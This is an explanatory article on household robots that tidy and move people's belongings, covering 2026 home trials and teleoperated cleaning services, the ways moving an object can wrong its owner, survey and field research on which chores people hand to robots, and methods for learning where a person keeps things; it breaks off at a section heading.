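# Norms for household robots that move, tidy and reorganize people's belongings

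## What does a tidying robot decide when it moves a thing?

Household robots do domestic work such as cleaning floors, folding laundry or putting things away. The most common kind, the robot vacuum, has been in shops for more than twenty years, and for nearly all of that time it steered around whatever lay on the floor. Since 2025 companies have begun to offer robots with arms and hands, including vacuums that pick up socks and humanoids (roughly human-shaped robots) that clear living rooms. Because these robots handle people's belongings, they raise a question that older vacuums hardly did, which is what a robot may move, where to, and on whose authority. A robot that puts a letter in a drawer has decided that the letter belongs there rather than on the table, possibly on behalf of someone who was out. Whether it may do so depends on norms, the rules that a household or a wider society holds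 about what one may, must or must not do.

### Rearranging a room and tidying it

In robotics, rearrangement means changing a room from its present arrangement of objects to a target arrangement. A receptacle is any place an object can go, such as a shelf, drawer, basket, table or bin, and an arrangement is a function that assigns each object to a receptacle. If P is the present arrangement and T is the target, a robot given both must move exactly those objects o for which P(o) ≠ T(o). The remaining work is physical, and consists of choosing the order of the moves, gripping the objects and getting around the furniture. The result is easy to score by counting the objects that ended up where T puts them.

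Tidying is rearranging objects toward a target that nobody has spelled out. When someone says "tidy the table" and leaves for work, the robot's cameras can detect the current arrangement, but the target exists at best in the minds of the home's occupants, who may not agree on it. Even four objects and six receptacles allow 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements, and the instruction rules out few of them. The robot has to fill in the target itself, partly from general custom (mugs go in kitchens) and partly from what it has learned about this home, for instance through a preference model, a learned function that predicts where a given person wants a given object. Because there is no list to score the result against, only the occupants can judge it.

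In an invented household, Maya bought the robot and is its account holder, the occupant whose login and instructions it treats as authoritative. She lives with her partner Tom, their ten-year-old son Leo, and a lodger, Ines. Leo's half-built Lego model, Tom's opened post, Ines's mug and a crumpled receipt are on the table they all share. Maya tells the robot to tidy the table, then leaves.

The robot must first recognise each object, and its label can be correct but too coarse. "Toy bricks" describes both Leo's model and a heap of loose bricks, and "paper" covers both the receipt and the post. The robot must then judge which things are out of place. A mug of tea on a table at eight in the morning is where it belongs, but the same mug may not be at midnight, and a single picture does not show whether Ines is coming back in a minute. Finally, the robot chooses a receptacle for each thing it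 judges out of place. Tom's post could go in a tray in the hall, on his desk, in a drawer or in the recycling, and households differ in which of these they use.

Last, the robot moves the thing, discards it or abstains, which is roboticists' term for leaving it where it is. In the notation above, the bin is one more receptacle, so a program that ranks receptacles by likelihood will rank the bin along with the shelf unless its designers add a limit. Mistakes also carry forward. If the robot has taken the model for loose bricks, it can handle every later step correctly for loose bricks and still pour Leo's work into the toy box.

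### The planner and the controller

Designers often use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, as the planner for everything up to the choice of receptacle. The surrounding program sends the model a camera picture, Maya's instruction, and a list of the receptacles in the room and the actions the robot can perform. The model returns a line such as "put the mug in the sink". The program turns this into a command, and after the move it sends a new picture and requests the next step. The model can find a sensible place for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen because its training data include a great many kitchens. The data include nothing about Ines, however, so its choice reflects what is usual. Some designs don't use a written line. In the first version of *Helix*, the software that the Californian company Figure uses to run its humanoids, the slower vision-language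 part passes the controller a latent representation, which is in effect a list of numbers. Someone who later wants to know why the robot took the letter therefore has no written instruction to check.

A learned control policy turns what the robot senses into movement. Engineers commonly train one on recordings of the task, so that it learns to predict the next small motion from the current camera images and the current position of the body. Helix's policy outputs a new action 200 times a second. The next version uses more inputs. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, its policy receives images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the position of every joint, and it controls the whole body down to single fingers. A policy of this kind has no separate place for a rule about who owns the object it is handling, unless someone builds one. Its behavior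 comes from its training examples. In the demonstration in Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the robot holds a bin and scoops blocks from a table into it, tosses a pillow back on the couch and switches off the television with the remote. The handling is impressive, but the same scoop on Maya's table would destroy Leo's model.

### What the machines could do by late 2026

The best data on tidying in unfamiliar homes come from Figure itself. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was running tasks there "without any new training". The robot ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and attempted three chores 140 times each. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed account in Korean, gives the company's counts for Helix 2.5 and for an otherwise identical system that had not been pretrained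 on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human activity.

| Task | What counted as success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
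| All trials | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text gives 9% for the system without pretraining, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

The robot did familiar chores in homes and with objects that were new to it. Figure had tuned a separate version of the model for each chore on data from other places, and kept that version fixed through all 30 homes. Trials earned no partial credit, the robot had a minute for each toy, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Such strict scoring makes it hard to see how close the robot came to succeeding. If one assumes, crudely, that the robot had the same chance of success with each toy and that one toy did not affect the next, a 40% chance of clearing fourteen toys means about 94% per toy, or roughly one failure per room. Even a robot that handled fourteen things a day and got 99% of them right would get one wrong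 about every week.

Rivals criticised the reliability. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that Tony Zhao of the competing firm Sunday Robotics responded that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. It also reports that the roboticist Nikolai Ensslen took the 183 failures as proof that robots trained by imitation do not generalise at all. Ensslen's conclusion seems too strong. Pretraining raised the success rate almost sevenfold with everything else held equal, so something must have carried over into the new homes. Zhao's point stands, since few people would leave a machine alone with their belongings if it fails to finish the living room three times out of five.

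Both objections, however, concern whether the robot finishes the job, and the test leaves open whether it should have picked the things up at all. Figure obtained the toys for the test, and people scattered them over floors, sofas and tables before each trial, so every toy was out of place and belonged in the basket by design. Success meant toys in the basket, not an owner's approval, and no child lived there who might have wanted a toy left on the sofa. In the terms used above, Figure tested rearrangement with a known target. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a robot can handle objects in an unfamiliar room, but it does not measure whether the robot can judge which objects should be moved.

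The result does make that judgement more pressing. Fox (2026) points out in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Figure had trained its earlier tidying systems on data from the places where they would work. A robot that no longer needs such data can start clearing a home on the day it arrives, before it has had a chance to learn anything about the people who live there.

### Robots with a person at the controls

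Most of the humanoids that customers can hire do not yet make these judgements alone. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began paid cleaning visits in late July 2026 at $30 an hour. *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, from CBS News, describes the visits as part of a pilot open to 1,000 households. A person elsewhere operates each robot. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that this operator decides when to let the robot do a task by itself and when to take over. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says that vacuuming and wiping the kitchen counter are going well, but neither chore requires many decisions about anybody's belongings.

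Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a trial of the robot by a reporter from MIT Technology Review. The company told the reporter in the autumn that it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, so the scale is small so far. On the first visit the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, though the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping.

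A remote operator who decides for the robot can easily tell a half-built model from a heap of bricks, which removes much of the recognition problem. But the operator knows no more than a new robot would about where Tom keeps his post, and is one more person looking at it. Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, a profile by one of the startup's investors, states that the operator sees the home through the robot's cameras, and Tau uses the data from its visits to train later, more independent models. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's robots clear light clutter but do not touch anything involving medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay home for the whole visit. That adult can object to what the robot does, but nobody will be there to object once people have the robot work while they are out, as many presumably would want. Another service, Gatsby,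 charges $150 a visit and also uses remote operators for the harder parts of a job, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

In October 2025, the company 1X opened pre-orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot, NEO, with delivery expected in 2026. A year later, it was still taking pre-orders and promising that US deliveries would start in 2026. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, rightly treats these as plans, not as evidence that many homes have one. NEO is to come with basic autonomy, and its owner can book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Fortune (2025) described customers scheduling chores in an app for a remote operator to carry out.

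A simpler approach is to add an arm to a robot vacuum. The Saros Z70, which the Chinese maker Roborock put on sale in 2025, has a folding arm that lifts a few kinds of light object, such as socks, off the floor and drops them at a spot the user has chosen in the app. The robot therefore has less to guess, but it must still assume that a sock on the floor was not left there for a reason.

### Four ways to wrong someone by moving a thing

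Even if the robot tidying Maya's table never drops anything, it can still wrong people in at least four ways. The first is damage. If the robot scoops Leo's Lego model into the toy box, it destroys what he made without scratching a brick, because what he made was the way the bricks fitted together.

Loss means that a person no longer has a thing, or still has it but cannot find it. If the receipt was Ines's only proof of purchase for a coat she meant to return, putting it in the bin cost her the price of the coat. Tom's post is only two metres from where he left it, but it is in a drawer he never opens, so when his bill falls due it is as useless to him as if it had been thrown away.

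Exposure means showing something private to people its owner did not choose. Tom left his letter among the other things on the table, perhaps folded or under the envelope. If the robot puts it face up in the hall tray, Ines and every visitor can read it. If a remote operator is controlling the robot, the operator can see the letter through the cameras before the robot touches it.

Moving a thing causes disruption when it spoils an activity the thing was part of. Ines's mug is clean, undamaged and in its usual cupboard, where she will find it at once, but she had not finished her tea. Leo had only stopped building his model to go to school, and the pieces he had sorted for the next step were part of that activity even though he had not attached them yet.

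Better hands will mostly help a robot avoid damage, and only some of it. The remaining damage and the other problems depend on facts that are not in the camera image: what the receipt was for, which drawers Tom opens, who comes through the hall, and whether Ines is on her way back from the door. Different people know these facts. Maya, who gave the instruction, may know none of them, and she doesn't own the model, the post or the mug.

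## What do people want a robot to move, and what do they keep for themselves?

*Exploring the role of robots in home organization* (Pantofaru, Takayama and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to asking whether people like Maya want a robot to put their things in order. The researchers, who worked at the California robotics company Willow Garage, interviewed people about how they organize and store things at home, including what had worked, what had failed and how the family dealt with it. They thought that chores are hard to give to robots partly because people have strong feelings about their home lives. They offered their conclusions as hypotheses to test with future prototypes. Later researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of how much people want a robot to do a given chore.

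### What people say they want

The largest survey, in *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covers chores of every kind. The team asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each of about 2,000 activities for them. The activities came from records of how people spend their time and from the how-to site WikiHow. Scrubbing the bathroom floor was among the highest-scoring activities, and games and other recreation scored lowest. The team collected the ratings to choose realistic tasks for testing simulated robots, so they did not ask for reasons.

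Ray, Pang and colleagues, in *Why Automate This?*, a paper from 2026, looked for the reasons in other data. They sorted the tasks into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, a government study in which people log what they did, and compared the wish for a robot with the time people spend on each category. A smaller group in the government study had also rated how they felt during three activities of the previous day, for instance how happy they were or how much pain they were in. (Li and colleagues give 1,461 respondents for the robot survey and Ray and colleagues 1,949. The higher figure fits better, because 1,949 people rating 50 tasks each makes about 49 ratings per task, and Li and colleagues report fifty.)

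The table gives the position of eight of the twenty household categories on each measure, where 1 is the most.

| Category | Wish for a robot | Time spent | Happiness | Meaning | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and food clean-up | 2 | 5 | 18 | 19 | 7 |
| Interior cleaning | 3 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Laundry | 7 | 4 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Mail and messages (except e-mail) | 10 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
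| Interior arrangement, decoration and repairs | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Household and personal organization and planning | 17 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Storing household items, including food | 18 | 13 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Preparing food and drink | 20 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

Ray and colleagues found that, across all activities, the time people spent on an activity did not predict their desire for a robot to do it. Cooking takes more time than any other household category, yet it is the one people least want a robot to do. The best predictors were low happiness and pain. Men and women differed somewhat. Men were most eager to hand over activities that made them unhappy, and women those that caused them stress.

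Arranging, organizing and storing are the categories closest to a tidying robot's work, and all three are in the bottom half. Arranging is easy to explain because people find it the most meaningful of the twenty, though they also report a lot of pain while doing it, probably because the category includes repairs. Storing is harder to explain, since people find it the least meaningful and fairly painful but still mostly don't ask for a robot. They may expect to lose track of things a robot has put away, or they may find the job too small to need help. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

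The ranking has other limitations. It doesn't show how far apart the scores are. The researchers assigned tasks to categories by hand, and a task like picking up toys could reasonably count as cleaning, which ranked third, or storing, which ranked eighteenth. The scale ran from "less beneficial" to "most beneficial", so respondents could rate a task highly because they thought it generally useful, without wanting a robot to do it in their own home.

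A bigger gap for shared homes is that nobody asked respondents how they would feel about a robot moving their things on someone else's instructions. Respondents rated what a robot might do for them, as if each chore were theirs to delegate. Ines might give a high rating to a robot that tidied her room when she told it to, and a very low one to Maya's robot if it tidied Ines's room on Maya's instructions.

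### Cleaning around things and moving them

Cleaning and organizing differ partly in their mechanics. Cakmak and Takayama (2013), in *Towards a comprehensive chore list for domestic robots*, analysed household chore lists for shared structure. According to Ray and colleagues, cleaning makes up nearly half of all chores on these lists, and cleaning tasks share a basic form in which someone applies a tool to a stationary surface. Organizing requires moving the objects themselves.

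Cleaning is a more popular chore for a household robot than organizing, but it often requires some organizing. A robot cannot wipe Maya's table without lifting Tom's post, for example. It could, however, put each thing back exactly where it was, which requires remembering positions but not deciding where post belongs. That would suit people who want cleaning without organizing, but a robot trained to leave surfaces clear would not do it. Cakmak and Takayama also argued that people need to be able to program domestic robots themselves, at different levels of detail, and whether to put things back or put them away seems a good candidate for such a setting.

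Help with lifting and carrying may matter more to older people. *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) reports that older adults interviewed in their own homes preferred physical help to social or care-related support. This agrees with earlier research and is an argument for robots with hands. But someone who wants help lifting a box may still want to choose where it goes.

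### What people did for their robot vacuums

Few people who answer such surveys are likely to have lived with a robot that handles objects, but many have lived with a robot vacuum. Researchers have studied what owners did with their vacuums.

*Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008), by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, surveyed 379 owners of iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum. It found that 180 of them (48%) had changed something at home to help the robot, typically by clearing away wires, moving furniture or tucking in rug tassels. Most of these owners made the changes after seeing the robot work, but 38 did so before first switching it on. The results are self-reported, and more than 90% of the respondents came through a Craigslist advertisement in San Francisco. The sample probably included few people who had given up on their robots.

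Studies in homes also found that cleaning robots, which couldn't pick anything up, led people to tidy more themselves. Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* describes a field study by the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi, in which some households decided that a robot able to clean under the furniture was worth the extra effort of keeping clutter off the floor. For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave Roombas to nine households in Switzerland, with 30 members in total. They followed the households for six months through 44 interviews and through diaries that recorded 634 cleaning tasks. Most people said the robot had made them notice their clutter and tidy up more.

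People limited where and how long they let the robot run. A 71-year-old woman feared it would mark her Persian carpets, so she left them where they were and ran it only in the kitchen. Another woman did not want "something as artificial as a robot" in the room where she painted; she tried it there once and felt that it disturbed the mood. Children built walls of furniture and other obstacles to keep the robot out. About a third of the recorded runs lasted fifteen minutes or less, because people tended to stop the robot by hand instead of letting it finish. In all these cases people protected a place or a moment without having to explain to the robot what was special about it.

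People's expectations were a poor guide to what they did later. Fink and colleagues had participants rate the robot on a seven-point scale before they had seen it. Those who later made it part of their routine had given it the lowest average rating (4.5), and those who later rejected it had given it the highest (5.7). With ratings from only fifteen people, this is at most a hint that we shouldn't trust what people say about robots they have not tried. Affection did not guarantee use either. The owner of the Persian carpets talked to her robot, said she felt attached to it and once phoned the researchers because she worried that it would lack attention while she was on holiday, but she stopped using it after about three months.

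In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) compared plans with behaviour more directly. They gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and followed each for six months, making 149 visits in a little over a year. At the first visit, participants drew a floor plan and coloured in where they meant to use the robot. At later visits, they marked where they had used it. One household expected the robot to replace most of their vacuuming but ended up using it on a few spots. Another reported doing ten of eleven listed activities with the robot after two weeks, but none at the end, not even cleaning. The marked floor plans still relied on memory, and the Swiss diaries relied on people writing things down, but both are closer to behaviour than opinions about an imaginary robot are.

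### From floors to tables and drawers

Some of this should hold for robots with hands. Households will probably still adapt to the robot, keep it out of certain places and use it differently from how they planned. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, a study of 24 people in private homes using interviews, tours and trial robots, likewise identified the physical environment and people's interventions after breakdowns as main themes.

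A robot vacuum, however, does not decide where a sock goes. In the Roomba studies, people picked up their own things and put them wherever they liked, so the studies include no disagreements between a person and a robot about where something belongs. A vacuum's failures are also easier to notice and fix, because anyone can see leftover dirt and remove it in a few minutes, while a letter in the wrong drawer may go unnoticed for weeks. A robot with hands is meant to take over the work of clearing the floor, but the fact that owners did this work to help a Roomba does not show that they would let another robot do it for them.

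People may also have trusted the vacuum more than they will trust later household robots. One Atlanta household would not let the researchers see the upstairs bedrooms and offices, although they used the robot most there. They apparently minded a visitor in those rooms more than a vacuum. A humanoid with cameras, and possibly a remote operator watching through them, is more like a visitor.

There is less research on belongings themselves. Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, studied how people organize real kitchens, published the data and tested them on the problem of returning an object to its place. The data show where people keep things, but not whether they would let a robot decide. Researchers could test this in a home trial by counting how often people move an object back after the robot has put it away. This would be better evidence than a rating from 1 to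 10 because moving an object back is behaviour and takes some effort.

### Coggins on housework and the self

Coggins, a philosopher of technology, gives two reasons to be careful about handing housework to robots. One is that it may not save much work. In *More work for Roomba?*, Coggins (2022) draws on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who studied how household machines changed American homes. Before the cast-iron stove, a typical dinner was a stew that cooked in one pot over a fire, mostly unattended. The stove had an oven and several hobs, so families began to expect roasts and cakes, and the cook had to stand over it. Men no longer had to chop wood for the fire, but women had more to do. Coggins expects robots to have similar effects, changing the steps of a chore, adding new responsibilities and raising people's expectations.

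The Roomba survey supports part of this. With the robot, the number of households that vacuumed every day rose from 22 to 37, and the number that vacuumed monthly or less fell from 46 to 22, which looks like a rise in standards. Most owners (243) still did some vacuuming by hand, but 135 never did. Sung and colleagues did not measure hours, and Ray and colleagues cite other research in which robot vacuums reduced the time people spent cleaning. The evidence is therefore stronger for Coggins's claim that robots change housework than for the claim that they do not reduce it. Rising expectations could matter more for tidying than for vacuuming. Once a robot can clear the table every afternoon, Maya may come to expect a clear table every evening and to see Leo's half-built model as a nuisance.

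Coggins's other reason concerns what a home is for. *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (2024), Coggins's doctoral thesis, sets out three accounts. In the relief account, from liberal thought, home is a refuge where people recover from work and public life. Coggins objects that somebody has to cook and clean before anyone can rest there, and that person has usually been a woman. In the production account, Marxist and feminist writers therefore describe the home as a workplace whose unpaid labour keeps the economy running. Coggins finds this too narrow, because a parent who reads a bedtime story is doing more than producing a rested worker.

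Coggins's own answer is the maintenance account, on which people look after themselves partly by looking after their homes. Coggins takes from Axel Honneth the idea that people need love and recognition at home to keep the self-esteem with which they can demand respect elsewhere, and draws on Iris Marion Young to link this to objects. Someone who dusts a photograph of a dead parent may stop and think about how that parent shaped them. Coggins adds the example of a family that likes the beach and keeps clean towels folded in a particular closet, ready for a trip. The closet reminds them of something they share. Young also described old people who suffered psychologically in care homes that did not let them arrange their own rooms, because nothing around them reflected who they were.

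For Coggins, privacy includes being able to withdraw from other people's demands as well as keeping information secret, and housework helps provide it by making the home a place to rest. A robot can take away some of that privacy without recording anything, for example by repeatedly needing rescue or attention while its owner is trying to read.

### Would people gladly hand it over?

The survey gives a good deal of support to the view that most people would be glad to be rid of chores. Cleaning the kitchen ranks second among the tasks people want robots to do, and nineteenth of twenty for meaning. By contrast, Coggins, following Young, mentions dusting, putting away laundry and washing dishes as occasions for reflection or for listening to one's partner.

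Coggins's thesis anticipates some of this by warning against glorifying housework, noting that many people do it under financial or social pressure, and limiting its claims about benefits to work that people do willingly. An average can also hide rare moments, since someone who finds dusting dull every week may still value the minute with the photograph. But if the benefits are occasional and depend on having a choice, they are a fairly good reason to let people choose whether to do a chore themselves, which is compatible with having a robot that washes the dishes.

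The account is more convincing about arranging than about labour. The beach towels' place in the closet matters because the family chose it. A robot could wash and fold the towels every week and put them back there, and the closet would still remind the family of the beach. If it moved them to a more efficient shelf in the cellar, it would do the same amount of work but defeat the purpose of the arrangement. The care homes fit this reading too. Young complains that the residents could not decide how to arrange their rooms, and this complaint would hold however much of the cleaning they did themselves.

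The survey partly supports this narrower claim. Interior arrangement ranks first for how meaningful people find it but only fourteenth for how much they want a robot to do it, which would make sense if people like to make these choices themselves. But the category includes decoration and repairs, which are quite different from putting things away. Storing things, which is closer to everyday tidying, ranks last for meaning. People may care very little about putting towels away themselves, even if they care a great deal about choosing where the towels go.

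Coggins admits that the account describes an ideal home and that it is unclear how to create such homes. Coggins also writes about a household's collective wants as if its members had agreed on them. In many homes, one person chose the closet for the towels and the others put up with it. A robot that returns the towels there maintains that person's arrangement.

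## How does a robot learn where one person keeps things?

A robot can return the beach towels to the family's closet only if it has learned they go there. Preference models use the known places of a few objects to predict where the rest go. The simplest method is for someone to name a place for every object in the house, but this is tedious and doesn't cover anything bought later.

### How much people differ

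A robot can infer only some placements from general custom. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drag objects to places in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. For each pair of people, they divided the number of placements both had made by the number of distinct placements either had made. The average was 0.27, so two people placing ten objects would typically agree on about four. People agreed more in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably because a stove or a sink makes some places much handier than others.

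*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) points out that some objects have a place that nearly everyone agrees on, while others move between rooms. It argues that a robot should use this difference to decide when to learn about the particular person.

### Borrowing other people's habits

Online shops recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes, a technique called collaborative filtering. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) applied it to organizing shelves in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*. Their program predicts whether a person would keep two objects together, such as tea and sugar, rather than predicting a shelf directly, because these pairings make sense in any kitchen even though the shelves differ.

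The team asked 1,284 people online about pairs of groceries. An answer of "yes, on the same shelf" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Each person rated only about 30 of the 179 pairs, and the program predicts the missing ratings with the formula

rating = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s(pair) · t(person)

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The term b(pair) is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and b(person) is high for people who tend to group things. The last term represents individual taste. The program calculates it by multiplying s and t, two lists of three numbers, entry by entry and adding the results. It adjusts all these values until the formula reproduces the known ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values.

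Suppose that μ, the average of the survey answers, is 0.375. If tea and sugar have a pair value of 0.10, Maya has a personal value of −0.05, and the last term is 0.40, the predicted rating is 0.825. This is closer to 1 than to 0.5, so the program predicts that Maya keeps tea and sugar on the same shelf.

To find Maya's own values, the robot can look at her shelves and record a 1 for each pair of objects on the same shelf and a 0 for each pair on different shelves. It can also ask her about a few pairs. The program then divides the objects into groups, one per shelf, so that the pairs it separates have the lowest possible total predicted rating. The division is often a compromise, since someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce but not rice with tomato sauce. When 16 people rated every pair among 11 objects, only five accepted the arrangement that the program built from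 their own answers, and people moved two objects on average.

With 20 known ratings per person, the program's F-score was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for giving everyone the average rating for each pair. The F-score combines how often the program's predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. In another test, 15 people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves, and the researchers hid some of the objects from the program. It put 19% of the hidden objects on the wrong shelf when one was missing and 41% when ten were. People who did the same task for a stranger misplaced 7% when two were missing and 33% when ten were, so the task is also hard for people when most of the objects are missing. In 25 runs with a two-armed research robot, each with 15 objects already in place and two to put away, the program chose the right shelf for 82% of the objects.

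Groups are not enough for a desk or a dinner table, where the exact position matters. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, therefore built NeatNet, which learns a short list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a person's tidying style. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes the name and position of each object in a scene that the person has arranged, and outputs the vector. The decoder takes the vector and a set of objects, and outputs a position for each. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

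(predicted positions − actual positions)² + β × KL

The KL term measures how far the encoder's estimate is from a standard bell curve, and β sets the term's weight. The term keeps people's vectors close enough together for neighbouring vectors to represent similar tastes. Each person's vector is too short to store every object's position, so it has to hold facts that help place many objects, such as whether the person is left-handed. NeatNet also receives object names as numbers, which are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. It can therefore place a pencil by treating it much like a pen, even if no arrangement it has seen included a pencil.

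Kapelyukh and Johns collected arrangements from 75 people in a web simulator, trained NeatNet on data from 67 of them and had the other eight rate the results from 0 to 10. NeatNet scored 8.76 on average when it re-created a scene that the person had already tidied. It scored 3.63 when a neutral vector replaced the person's own, so the vector clearly captures personal taste. Copying the person's earlier arrangement scored 8.51 on average, and it scored higher than NeatNet on the office desk. With eight raters, the differences between NeatNet and copying are too small to matter. If a robot has seen a room tidy and nothing has been added since, a record of where everything stood may work as well as a model.

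### Turning examples into a rule

Both methods need arrangements or ratings from many other people. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) instead used a large language model, since its training text already contains a great deal about household objects. The program writes a person's example placements as lines of code and has the model complete a comment that summarizes them. In one case, a yellow shirt and white socks went in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt went in the closet. The model summarized this as light-colored clothes going in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet. A second prompt gives the model this summary, a list of new objects and the receptacles, and the model fills in where each object goes.

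The summary also makes recognition easier, because the robot's image classifier only has to tell light clothes from dark ones, not name each garment. The classifier was right for 95.5% of objects when choosing among the summary's categories, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scene.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios with two to five receptacles each. It placed 91.2% of new objects correctly. Accuracy fell to 78.5% without the summary step and to 45.6% without any examples, compared with roughly 30% for guessing. Without examples, the model's placements were sensible but often not what the person wanted. When a human wrote the summary, accuracy rose to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from poor summaries. Some summaries only listed the example objects, which doesn't help with new ones, and others merged the top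 and bottom drawers into "drawers".

On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Once the classifier had assigned a category, the language model always chose the right receptacle. The failures came from finding the object (92.5% success), recognising it (95.5%) and handling it (96.2%). Multiplying these three rates gives the overall 85%.

A small example shows how a rule can fit everything a person has shown the robot and still be wrong. Suppose Maya gives three placements, and the model completes the last line:

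```
pick_and_place("phone charger", "desk drawer")
pick_and_place("headphones", "desk drawer")
pick_and_place("paperback novel", "bookshelf")
# Summary: Put electronics in the desk drawer and books on the bookshelf.
```

The next object is an e-reader, which belongs in the desk drawer under the rule because it is an electronic device. But Maya keeps it on the bookshelf, where she goes for something to read. Her own rule, if she has one, is that things to read go on the bookshelf and accessories go in the drawer. Both rules fit all three placements, so even a perfect summariser could only guess between them. A robot using collaborative filtering would guess from other people's habits, and would be right if people otherwise like Maya keep e-readers with their books. If Maya corrects the robot, she rules out the electronics rule, but the tablet she uses to read the news and Leo uses to play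 games is just as ambiguous.

Wu and colleagues gave the model two examples for every receptacle, one more than Maya gave for her bookshelf. They also built their scenarios around sorting criteria such as category, function or material, so there was always a short rule to find, but real people may not follow one when they put things away.

Later systems vary this method. According to a brief review in *PARAssist* (2026), one team fine-tuned a language model on a user's placement preferences, making them part of the model itself. Another used the user's earlier feedback about which tasks to give the robot, along with abstract concepts such as "fragile objects", to predict how the user would want a new task handled. Others have the robot ask questions, which raises the separate problem of deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

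### The same methods on real people's shelves

The figures above come from different tests, so they do not show which method works best. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, compared the methods on one benchmark, PARSEC. To build it, they hired 72 people online, each of whom arranged six sets of objects in one storage place, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. For each test item, the researchers took one arrangement as the target and removed some or all of its objects. The program had to put them back, and could use the person's other five arrangements and whatever was still on the shelves.

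Both a person's earlier arrangements and the current state of the shelves can help a robot decide where something goes. In the paper's example, a person has kept peanut butter in several places but now wants it beside the bread, with the other things for making sandwiches. The earlier arrangements show that the peanut butter could go in several places, and the current shelves show where the bread is.

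Ramachandruni and Chernova's own program, ContextSortLM, uses both. A language model first writes rules for each earlier arrangement, much as in TidyBot. The model then merges these rules into one structured list, in which an object may have several valid places. Finally, the program writes out the shelves' current contents as placement commands, adds the list, and has the model complete the commands for the objects not yet placed.

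The comparison included ConSOR, which looks only at the current shelves, and APRICOT, which normally asks the user questions but could not do so here. The table gives the share of objects that each program put exactly where the person had chosen.

| Program | Earlier arrangements it used | Used current shelves | Correct places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | All five | Yes | 59% |
| APRICOT, without questions | All five | Yes | 53% |
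| TidyBot | One, picked at random | No | 44% |
| ConSOR | None | Yes | 37% |
| Collaborative filtering | All five | No | 28% |
| NeatNet | All five | No | 28% |

TidyBot's accuracy fell from 91% on its own test to 44% on this one, even though it had moved from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-4. One reason is that it had only one earlier arrangement to learn from. Another is that real people are less consistent than written rules. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that a real person's arrangements of a fridge resembled each other less than those of an invented user who followed fixed rules. NeatNet's result is weak evidence against its design, because NeatNet has to learn each storage place separately. With 72 people spread over 15 places, it had about four other people to learn from for each place instead of 67.

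An exact match is also a harsh standard, because a person may be happy with a place they did not choose. The researchers therefore had 108 other people study someone's earlier arrangements and judge the arrangements that four of the programs had made. 61% found that ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly when the storage place had different kinds of surface, as a fridge does, and about 40% did when all the shelves were alike. The raters tolerated most variations but objected when something unsuitable took up a spot with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. However, they did not know the owner, so their judgments show what looks plausible to an onlooker, which may not be what the owner would accept.

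ContextSortLM treats every earlier placement as evidence of what the person likes, a weakness that would matter in a lived-in home. A coffee mug that somebody absent-mindedly left in the fridge can distort its list.

### Explaining a placement

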